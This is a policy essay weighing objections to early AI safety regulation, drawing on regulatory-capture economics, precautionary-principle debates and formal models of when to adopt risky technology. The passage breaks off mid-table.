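# The costs of acting too early on AI risk: regulatory capture, entrenched incumbents and lost benefits

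## The four objections to early precaution

In AI policy, a precaution is a step that a government or company takes against a possible harm before anyone has firm evidence that it will occur. Since about 2023, the fiercest arguments have been about precautions on frontier models, the most generally capable AI models of their time. Some researchers and executives fear that such models could help to kill very large numbers of people. Some also see an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics raise four objections to early precaution. They say it would entrench the firms that already lead the market, give those firms control over their regulators, deprive the public of benefits in the meantime, and draw attention away from harms that AI causes now.

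People who want action before proof argue that some harms allow no second try. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden concede in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that scientists have no consensus on how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it probable. They hold that states must act anyway under the precautionary principle, by which uncertainty is no excuse for delay when harm may be irreversible. The second argument is that AI advances faster than legislatures act. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in only four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law, so if it waits for proof before starting, the law may come long after the harm.

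### The measures in dispute

"Regulating AI" covers anything from a duty to publish documents to a prohibition, and an objection that is fatal to one measure can be trivial against another. From light to heavy:

| Measure | What a developer faces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | Must publish safety procedures and test results and report incidents; needs no permission to release | California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025 |
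| Mandatory testing | Must let a qualified outsider test the model; a bad result does not by itself stop release | Third-party tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Pre-release approval | May not release the model, or train it further, until it passes | The US system for certifying aircraft |
| Pacing | May keep developing, but frontier capabilities may advance only so fast | A cap on the yearly growth of computation used in training |
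| Ban | May not develop the models in question, for a time or for good | The six-month pause that an open letter demanded in March 2023, and that never happened |

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it rests on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on that scale, while licensing that also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranks high. Kapoor and Narayanan want advocates of restriction to say where they would stop, because they expect them to demand increasingly heavy restrictions. Open-weight models trail the most advanced models by months,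 so a restriction on the leading companies alone soon fails to contain a capability, and containing it then requires a heavier restriction.

### The arguments, premise by premise

**Entrenchment.** Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, presses this objection in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Spelled out, it runs:

1. Safety rules bring costs, such as lawyers and audits, that do not shrink in proportion to the size of the firm.
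2. Incumbents can absorb those costs. Some smaller rivals cannot, so they leave the market or never enter.
3. The rules outlast the uncertainty that prompted them, so the incumbents' advantage lasts too.
4. The public loses more from weaker competition than it gains in safety.

Premise 2 can be tested by counting the firms that enter and leave the market before and after a rule takes effect. Dickinson cites California's official forecast that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the costs of complying with its 2018 consumer privacy law. But this was only a forecast, and the law reached far beyond one industry. A frontier AI rule may apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training, in which case many small firms would have no compliance costs.

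The second objection is **regulatory capture**, in which industry influence makes public policy serve the industry at the public's expense. Dickinson is also a good source for this objection.

1. Officials who write rules for a new technology lack expertise, and get it from the firms that build the technology.
2. Those firms have a great deal riding on the wording, while each voter has very little.
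3. The firms' advice therefore moves the rules toward what suits them.
4. The public would be better off without the resulting rules.

Researchers can check premise 3 by comparing successive drafts of a bill with what lobbyists asked for. Dickinson's own example, the privacy law, doesn't fit his thesis neatly. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative that a wealthy property developer was funding. Industry lobbyists helped to soften it and, on his account, left the dominant platforms room to argue that their practices fell outside it. Yet he grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights. So in this case premise 3 seems to hold, but premise 4 is doubtful.

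**Lost benefits.** The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an extreme version of this objection in a manifesto, claiming that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that a death AI would have prevented is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

1. AI will do great good, above all in medicine and science.
2. A precaution delays some of that good or prevents it.
3. What the public loses in this way exceeds the harm that the precaution averts.

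Andreessen's argument requires premise 2 to hold for any slowing at all, and premise 3 to hold without anyone having weighed the other side. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues more carefully that strict regulation now would fall mostly on the better uses of AI, such as faster scientific research, and leave wasteful and malicious ones in place. Evidence bears most directly on premise 2, because delays and their effects can be measured. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. He wants faster approval of the medicines that frontier models help to discover but stricter control of the models themselves, so he finds the objection sound for drug regulation and weak for AI regulation.

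**Distraction.** This objection is that focusing on future AI risks distracts regulators from present harms. In their reply to the 2023 open letter, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors urged regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, including exploitative labour practices, instead of an imagined apocalypse.

1. Legislators' time, news coverage and research money are limited.
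2. Attention to existential risk uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms are real and serious, and they go without remedy as a result.

The whole argument depends on premise 2, which could easily be false because alarm about one danger of AI might make people more willing to regulate the others. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to test whether it does.

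The four objections apply differently to the measures in the table. A transparency rule delays no release, so the lost-benefits objection hardly applies, and entrenchment is a concern only to the extent that the paperwork is expensive. Entrenchment, capture and lost benefits are all serious objections to pre-release approval, because the developer pays for the test, waits for the answer, and has a strong reason to court the official who gives it. The lost-benefits objection is strongest against pacing and bans. Their effect on competition is less obvious, since a limit that binds only the leaders would let the followers catch up, while a limit on everyone would keep developers in their current order. Distraction does not depend on how strict the measure is, because a mild bill about extinction can take up as many committee hearings as a severe one.

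### Who presses which objection

Free-market writers and investors make the first three objections. Their favourite analogy is American Prohibition, when sincere Baptists and profit-seeking bootleggers both wanted alcohol banned. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen used it against calls for AI regulation, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts "AI safety advocates" as the Baptists. On this view, incumbents profit from rules that believers support on moral grounds. These critics therefore want fewer new rules. Dickinson would leave nearly everything to general law on fraud, contract and injury, which courts extend to new technologies case by case.

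Many researchers who study present harms also raise the objections about capture and distraction, but draw the opposite conclusion. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) want to reclaim AI governance from "capitalistic capture" through redistribution and democratic control of the technology. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, lopsided regulation or none.

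Both sides use the word "capture" but disagree about what happens. In capture by stricter rules, incumbents obtain rules that keep rivals out, while in capture by weaker rules, firms obtain lax rules, exemptions or no rules. Evidence that companies lobbied to weaken a safety bill supports Ericson and colleagues but not Andreessen. It may even count against him if those companies are the incumbents who were supposed to profit from the bill.

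Kapoor and Narayanan belong to neither camp. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they oppose what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the frontier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but their argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. Dickinson's argument also covers laws on present harms, since most of the statutes he criticizes concern deepfakes, manipulative web design and discriminatory algorithms. A reader who accepts his case against early AI safety law therefore has to reject many of those laws too.

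### What regulators cannot know early

The knowledge problem underlies the first three objections. Regulators lack the information to write good rules early. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1930s and 1940s that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, much of it unspoken, and that no central planner can collect it. Dickinson applies this to AI, arguing that to regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would have to understand the sensors and software, how much risk people in each place will accept, and what they would trade for convenience. He adds that scientists still disagree about moderate drinking after a century of interest in the question. A statute written without enough knowledge makes a guess legally binding, and legislators seldom return to correct it.

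This argument concerns two kinds of ignorance, and only one has much to do with timing. Central regulators never acquire Hayek's scattered knowledge of preferences and circumstances, however long they wait, as Dickinson himself insists. If that were reason enough to reject a rule, it would also be reason to reject aircraft certification today. Waiting can remedy technical ignorance about which dangers are real, what form they take and how to test for them.

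Amodei describes that second kind from inside Anthropic, which has a voluntary safety framework. He warns that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort is likely to go to requirements that matter very little, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. The figure seems to be a rough impression rather than a measurement. Still, Amodei favours regulation, and a company can rewrite its own framework far more easily than Congress can rewrite a law. For this reason Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules, which would gather the missing information.

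But waiting can also make a technology harder to control, a dilemma the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. He observed that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him. By the time the need is plain, people have built their work and institutions around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the more general point that the conditions that give a society knowledge of a risk often work against those that let it control the risk. Control takes technical skill, legal authority, administrative capacity and political support, and an entrenched industry can weaken at least the political support.

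Critics of early rules often cite the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, while advocates cite the second. But *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* bases its lost-benefits argument on the second half. It argues that strict regulation would do damage "at this point" because AI is already in wide use and nobody can practically withdraw it, which is an objection to rules that come too late. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed by keeping decisions easy to reverse and learning quickly from mistakes. That is good advice when people survive the mistakes.

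### What "speculative" and "premature" mean

Critics often call existential risk from AI speculative. Used carefully, the word means that nobody can estimate the probability from past frequencies. A car insurer can, because it has records of many similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that extinction by AI has no such comparison group. There is also no trusted theory from which to derive an estimate. For asteroids, astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones.

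Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on judgment, and they differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The highest quarter of the experts' estimates were at least a hundred times the lowest quarter of the forecasters', even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Track records cannot resolve the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

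They argue persuasively that governments should not base policy on these numbers, but that does not mean the risk is small. An unknown probability could be high or low, and Druzin and colleagues rest their case for action on that uncertainty.

The objection that a precaution is premature is separate from the objection that the danger is speculative. A precaution is premature if it comes so early that it leaves people worse off than waiting for more evidence would have. A cheap reporting duty may easily be worth adopting early even if the harm it addresses is speculative, while an expensive approval system for a well-documented harm may be premature when another year of evidence would have made the system much better at little risk.

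In 2026, at least one danger from AI stopped being speculative. Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier models pose real risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. This led him to move from supporting transparency rules to supporting mandatory testing, with a government power to block release. He runs one of the incumbents such a rule would cover, so his support could be read as self-interested. But his opponents Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight Institute essay, also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They would rather spend money on defences, because automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and defenders have used them well. Jackson (2026), of the research organisation RAND, expects in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*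 that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If they do, forecasters would in time have the data on frequencies that they now lack.

The risk from biological weapons is harder to judge. Amodei thinks serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones, while Kapoor and Narayanan stress how much an attacker who has the information must still do, from buying materials to acquiring laboratory skill. The risk of extinction remains entirely speculative, because there can be no record of past cases and there is still no way to decide between the expert estimate of 3% and the forecaster estimate of 0.38%.

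## What economic theory says about capture and entry

The entrenchment and capture objections both draw on an economic theory of regulation, which concerns who gains from a rule and who has the means to get it passed. The theory applies whether or not the danger behind the rule is real.

### Why a firm might want a rule

For most of the twentieth century, economists tended to see regulation as a well-meaning government's way of correcting market failures. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued instead in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has, to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

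Stigler's main example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The oil industry could have asked for a cash subsidy instead, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, until little remains for the firms that lobbied for it. A limit on entry or output protects existing firms. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He added that regulation will often slow the growth of new firms as well. For instance, new savings and loan companies were not allowed to attract deposits by paying more than the going rate in their community.

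Customers don't vote such rules down, even though they outnumber producers. Stigler's explanation comes largely from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. Suppose a rule moves $300 million a year from 100 million customers to three firms. Each customer loses $3, too little to justify the time it takes to find out about the rule, while each firm gains $100 million and can afford a staff of lobbyists. The three firms can also agree on how to share the cost of lobbying, whereas nearly all of the customers would leave the work to somebody else.

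Frontier AI seems to fit the pattern because it has only a few leading developers. But the customers who would pay higher prices if entry were restricted include banks, software companies and other large businesses, which can also organise. Stigler expected organised customers to resist, and he found that American states with many livestock farmers were slower to license veterinarians.

His evidence was mixed in other ways, and the best of it concerns trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, weight limits were tighter where railways had more to fear from trucks. His statistical test of occupational licensing produced much weaker results, as he acknowledged. One of his findings goes against the entrenchment objection.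 When the government shared out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. The theory predicts that an industry will try to keep outsiders out, but not that its biggest firms will always get the better of its smaller ones.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

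Stigler's theory had little room for people who want a rule because they think it is right, and the economist Bruce Yandle added them. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the analogy that Andreessen and R Street now apply to AI. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and those laws gave bootleggers a day without competition.

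Regulators were also content, because a blanket closing law is easy to administer. Yandle thought regulators minimise their own costs, including the cost of mistakes, and therefore prefer simple rules that apply to everyone. This matters for entry because a uniform duty usually burdens the smallest firms most.

The two-sided coalition also helps explain why rules last. Yandle later concluded that durable social regulation evolves when "two distinctly different groups" demand it (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*). If he is right, an early AI safety law backed by both sincere supporters and an industry that profits from it would be hard to repeal even after the evidence no longer supported it.

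Rules that protect incumbents are hard to remove, but it can be done. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman recalls working in the Nixon administration in 1971 on a plan to open trucking and railways to competition. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, blocked it because truckers and their union had frightened his members. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years all of it was law. By then inflation was high, and Congress was paying billions to keep bankrupt railways going.

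### What a fixed cost does to firms of different sizes

A rule can restrict entry without mentioning it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year, whatever its size, and that each developer would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit. A developer with less than $100 million in annual revenue would then lose money.

| Yearly revenue | Duty as a share of revenue | Profit before the duty | Profit after the duty |
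|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | $2 million | Loss of $8 million |
| $500 million | 2% | $50 million | $40 million |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | $2 billion | $1.99 billion |

The smallest firm closes, or never opens, unless investors cover its losses. The middle firm loses a fifth of its profit but stays in business, and the largest is barely affected.

Whether the largest firm comes out ahead is less clear. Taking over all of the smallest firm's customers would bring it $20 million in sales but only $2 million in profit, and it pays $10 million for the duty. But if weaker competition let it raise prices by 0.05% without losing sales, it would recover the $10 million. It would also gain if the small firm would otherwise have grown into a serious rival. The incumbent's motive therefore depends mostly on competition that hasn't happened yet, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to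 prove or rule out.

Rules that do a lot of good can also burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Large firms can bear the costs of American drug approval far better than small innovators can, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

Exempting small firms lets newcomers enter freely, but it cuts a firm's profit when it grows just past the limit. If the law covers only developers with revenue of at least $100 million, the smallest firm in the table pays nothing. A developer with revenue of $99 million makes a profit of $9.9 million. If it grows to $101 million, it owes the full duty and its profit falls to $100,000. It has to reach $199 million before it makes as much profit as it did when it was exempt.

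That gap equals the duty divided by the profit margin, or $100 million here, wherever the legislature sets the limit. A firm just under a $100 million limit therefore has to double in size before growth raises its profit, while a firm just under a $10 billion limit has to grow by only 1%. Firms near a low limit have reason to stay small, split up or sell themselves to an incumbent that already pays for compliance. The law would then restrict growth instead of entry, much as Stigler expected.

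Legislators can reduce the jump in cost by phasing the duty in. If its cost rose steadily from nothing at $100 million of revenue to the full $10 million at $600 million, each additional dollar of revenue would add two cents in compliance costs, so growing would never cost a developer more in compliance than it added in revenue. Some duties are hard to phase in, because part of a safety test may be worthless. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a developer with hardly any sales could release a very capable model. That is a reason to base the threshold on the computation used in training, although developers can aim to stay just below that threshold too.

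### How firms get weaker rules

Defeating the duty would save each of the three firms in the table $10 million immediately, while only the largest could hope to profit from keeping it. This is roughly why the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think firms find it easier to unite behind deregulation than behind entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) applies the term "capture" both to firms obtaining stricter rules, which worried Stigler, and to firms obtaining weaker ones, which it calls "corrosive" capture. For example, an agency may fail to enforce a law, or a national regulator may override stricter state rules.

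Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the book's last chapter, judge that industry pressure for weaker rules is probably now considerably more common than pressure for more regulation. They base this on case studies and their reading of the field rather than on a count. Peltzman similarly observes in his essay that industries resisted the consumer reforms of the early twentieth century, the labour reforms of the 1930s and the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s. He thinks this exposes a serious gap in Stigler's theory, which explains what happens inside an agency much better than why the agency exists. Firms often oppose the creation of a regulator, lose, and then follow its work more closely than anyone else does.

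In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that the older the commission became, the more it would take the railways' view. This suggests that an AI regulator set up early could later serve the industry, even if the industry opposed its creation. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

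Later economists worked out several ways in which the influence might operate. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed models in which officials hope for jobs in the industry, firms lobby by supplying information, or firms apply coercive pressure. Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella had already modelled coercion. In their model, a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down because a firm that wants to be left alone threatens political or legal retaliation. The model does not involve bribes or shared interests.

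The two kinds of capture can also occur together. Anat Admati, a finance professor who has campaigned for stricter bank regulation, warns in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues that capture may produce rules that are both inadequate and overly complex, and that create jobs for people who know the details. Under an AI law of this type, small developers would have to hire lawyers, while the leading developers could continue doing whatever had worried the public.

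### Why AI may be prone to capture

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few writers have described the problem in detail. Safety rules for AI have support from researchers, politicians and the public, who are the Baptists in Yandle's terms. Metcalf expects captured safety rules to create various harms and injustices, and he criticises several proposals for reducing the danger. He concludes by calling for caution about safety rules. This is weaker than a case against them, because a field can have great potential for capture without every rule in it being captured.

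The free-market R Street Institute argues that developers can capture regulation by using their expertise to shape legal definitions, such as who counts as a "developer" and who as a "user", so that the costs fall on other firms. It thinks incumbents have a strong motive to do this because their market is so competitive. The lead in frontier models has shifted among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and by the institute's figures, quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

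Olson's logic makes this less worrying, because fifteen rivals that keep overtaking one another will struggle to agree on a rule that helps only some of them. R Street's own remedy, private governance by insurers and competing standard-setters, also has a weakness, because it offers as a model the credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

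Any regulator of AI may have to depend on industry expertise, even if it hasn't been captured. In a formal model that the political scientist Nolan McCarty built for Carpenter and Moss's book, regulators of a complex industry need information that the firms hold, so policy can favour the firms even when the regulators are trying to serve the public. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the book, Wallach objects that McCarty assumes firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The objection is especially strong for frontier AI, because developers are themselves uncertain what their models might do and so can't give regulators that information.

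### From motive to public harm

If a leading AI company backs a licensing law that it would clearly profit from, that alone doesn't show the law is bad, though critics often conclude that it is. In the 2000s, for example, Philip Morris lobbied hard for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Congress enacted in 2009. Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company mainly wanted an environment hostile to upstart competitors. Even if he is right, whether the law was good for the public depends on its effect on smoking, and the company's motive is very weak evidence of that effect.

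Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry deliberately acted to cause an appreciable part of the move. Engstrom (2013) likewise stresses that a charge of capture requires a view of the public interest and a judgement about what policy would otherwise have been. Evidence that a regulation affects firms unequally isn't enough to show capture. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

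Scholars have skipped these steps too. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms, and called this predation. But a fixed cost would fall more heavily on small firms even if no large firm had lobbied for it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that learns about products while under political pressure. Moss and Carpenter count the paper among the research showing that large firms can gain an advantage without capture.

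Closer study can also overturn a textbook case of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers concluded that established stations had captured it. Moss and Jonathan Decker found in the historical record that engineers had feared interference, manufacturers had feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and broadcasters had been split, with some among the strongest supporters of expansion.

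Proof of capture does not by itself justify repealing a rule. Moss and Carpenter write the net value of a rule as *B − K − C*, where *B* is its benefit, *K* its ordinary cost and *C* the loss due to capture. Suppose a testing law prevents $300 million of harm a year and costs $100 million, and incumbents have changed it in ways that cost the public another $50 million, partly through higher prices. The law is still worth $150 million a year, which repeal would lose. If capture cost $250 million instead, the law would do $50 million of net harm a year, and the legislature should repair, replace or repeal it. Where firms have captured a regulator and weakened its rules, replacement makes more sense than repeal, because repeal would also remove the remaining restrictions those firms wanted gone.

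A critic can be right about an incumbent's motives and still be wrong about the law. The incumbent's expected profit is evidence about *C*, but most of the disagreement over rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe is about *B*, and nobody has a trustworthy estimate of it.

Wallach notes that the three-part test is so demanding that Carpenter and Moss can't name a case that meets it beyond dispute. The closest they come is airline regulation before 1978. Firms seldom leave written proof of intent, so a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that none occurred. But that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that capture did occur.

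### When the accusation serves the industry

A company that wants no rules at all can say that a proposed rule would help its biggest competitors, a tactic that some people in AI policy call "reverse regulatory capture". The accusation appeals to people who distrust large companies and might otherwise support the rule. It also works because, as Wallach explains, someone who has called an agency captured no longer has to show why a particular policy harms the public, and can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of special interests. He was criticizing academics who wanted more regulation, but his point applies equally to investors who want less.

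Some evidence suggests that people use the word "capture" selectively. In *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) gave interest groups that had taken part in drafting 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents the same definition of capture and asked whether it described the process. Groups involved in the same rule disagreed, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say yes. Some of them may have been right, since a captured agency would treat some groups unfairly. Still, a complaint of capture from a company that opposes an AI law is poor evidence by itself.

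Both sides' motives deserve the same scrutiny. An incumbent that asks for a $10 million duty may hope to keep rivals out, and an investor who opposes it as regulatory capture may own shares in companies that would have to pay it. Neither motive is evidence of how much harm the duty would prevent.

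## Models of when to act under uncertainty

A regulator who cannot estimate what a rule would prevent still has to decide whether to adopt it, because doing nothing is also a decision. Druzin and colleagues derive a legal duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle does not help regulators decide.

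### Risks on every side

The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein complains that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because restraint has risks too and nobody can show that it is safe either. If a government lets a developer release a new model, somebody may use it to build a weapon, but if it blocks the release, patients may die of a disease that the model would have helped to cure.

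He thinks people find it workable only because they look at one risk and overlook the others. They mind a loss more than a missed benefit, and they worry more about new hazards than about familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. Interested parties exploit this. In his example, European farmers invoked precaution against American competitors who relied far more on genetically modified crops. In Yandle's terms, the farmers were bootleggers using the Baptists' argument for their own gain.

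Milder versions of the precautionary principle, including the one Druzin and colleagues use, avoid the objection because they only remove the need for proof before acting. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, for instance, applies to "cost-effective" measures, so governments still have to compare the costs.

Sunstein then proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option", paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. For AI, that might mean hiring inspectors before there is much for them to inspect. When a harm could be catastrophic, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people underestimate the expected harm from very large losses.

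The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would sensibly take the second. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limits the rule to cases where nobody can assign probabilities, the risky option has an intolerable outcome, and the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. He also requires the threat to be realistic.

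Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, has published an argument that AI is a prime case for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Extinction does seem to fit the rule's conditions about probabilities and intolerable outcomes. The condition that people care little about gains above the status quo is much harder to accept, and anyone who presses the lost-benefits objection will reject it. A person with a fatal illness, for example, cares a great deal about what AI might add. Sunstein himself warns that maximin has serious problems when avoiding the worst case would eliminate large benefits or create uncertain risks.

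### A break-even calculation

Regulators can sometimes decide without probabilities if they know the range of possible benefits. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. Estimates for AI catastrophe fall on both sides of the cost, but a regulator can still ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to justify its cost.

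Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year precaution costs 0.2% of that year's output and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would destroy 20 years' output. If the risk is *p*, the expected benefit is 0.1 × *p* × 20, or 2*p* years of output. The precaution breaks even when 2*p* = 0.002, or *p* = 0.1%.

| Precaution | Expected cost, as a share of one year's output | Break-even risk |
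|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.2%, ends after a year | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Costs 3%, ends after a year | 3% | 1.5% |
| Costs 0.2%, with a 10% chance of lasting 20 further years | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Costs 0.2%, certain to last 20 further years | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The last two rows assume that the extra years bring costs but no benefit, as they would if the danger turned out not to exist. Under that assumption, the risk must be higher to justify a cheap rule that nobody can repeal than to justify a rule that is fifteen times as expensive but ends on time.

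Either median from the 2022 forecasting tournament, the forecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%, would justify the 0.2% measure, but only the experts' figure would justify the 3% one. The forecasters' figure would barely justify a cheap rule with a one-in-ten chance of persisting. The comparison is rough because extinction is worse than losing 20 years' output, and a one-year measure could hardly remove a tenth of a risk spread over the rest of the century.

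The "tenth" in the example is as much a guess as the risk, and if the measure worked half as well, every break-even figure would double. The example also doesn't discount the future, allow for the chance that the precaution causes a disaster of its own, or consider who bears the cost and whether weaker competition adds to it. Above all, it compares acting now with never acting, so a precaution can pass the test and still be premature.

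### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines what society learns while it waits. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology is. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one.

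A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss, which is the chance that disaster is about to strike, multiplied by the chance that the sector gets stuck and by the harm if it does. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and most of the others follow only when confidence is high that no disaster is coming. In the numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, the average wait is 20 years if one is coming, and half the sectors that have switched get stuck. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

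In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because faster progress also means greater damage, and when future gains are growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The model assumes no aversion to risk as such, so the planner's caution comes entirely from the chance of getting stuck with the technology.

The 40-year figure depends both on caution and on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the two technologies start at equal quality, so switching brings no gain at first. If the new technology began 50% more productive, their formula would have some sectors adopt it at once and all of them in just under 30 years. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the inputs and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

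Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but a government would need very detailed knowledge to set it, which is Hayek's knowledge problem again. The government can still improve on no regulation with a cruder policy that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets firms in the other sectors choose freely.

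All of this assumes that time alone reveals the danger. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if it is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. A planner puts the chance of harm at *μ* and values the second period at *δ* times the first.

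With *b* = 1, *d* = 4, *δ* = 0.9 and a 30% chance of harm, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But it reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner withdraws it if so. There is a 70% chance that AI is harmless, in which case the second period brings a benefit worth 0.9 today, or 0.63 on average. Adopting at once is therefore worth 0.43 overall, so the planner should adopt. With these numbers, learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 25% to about 39%. The general limit is (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs require a plus.

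Now suppose that nobody can withdraw AI once people have adopted it. With the same 30% chance of harm, the planner should not adopt it at all. At 20%, the planner should begin with about two-thirds of full adoption and wait for news, although without any prospect of learning full adoption would have been best. Gans sets out how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period:

| How people learn about harm | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot |
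|---|---|---|
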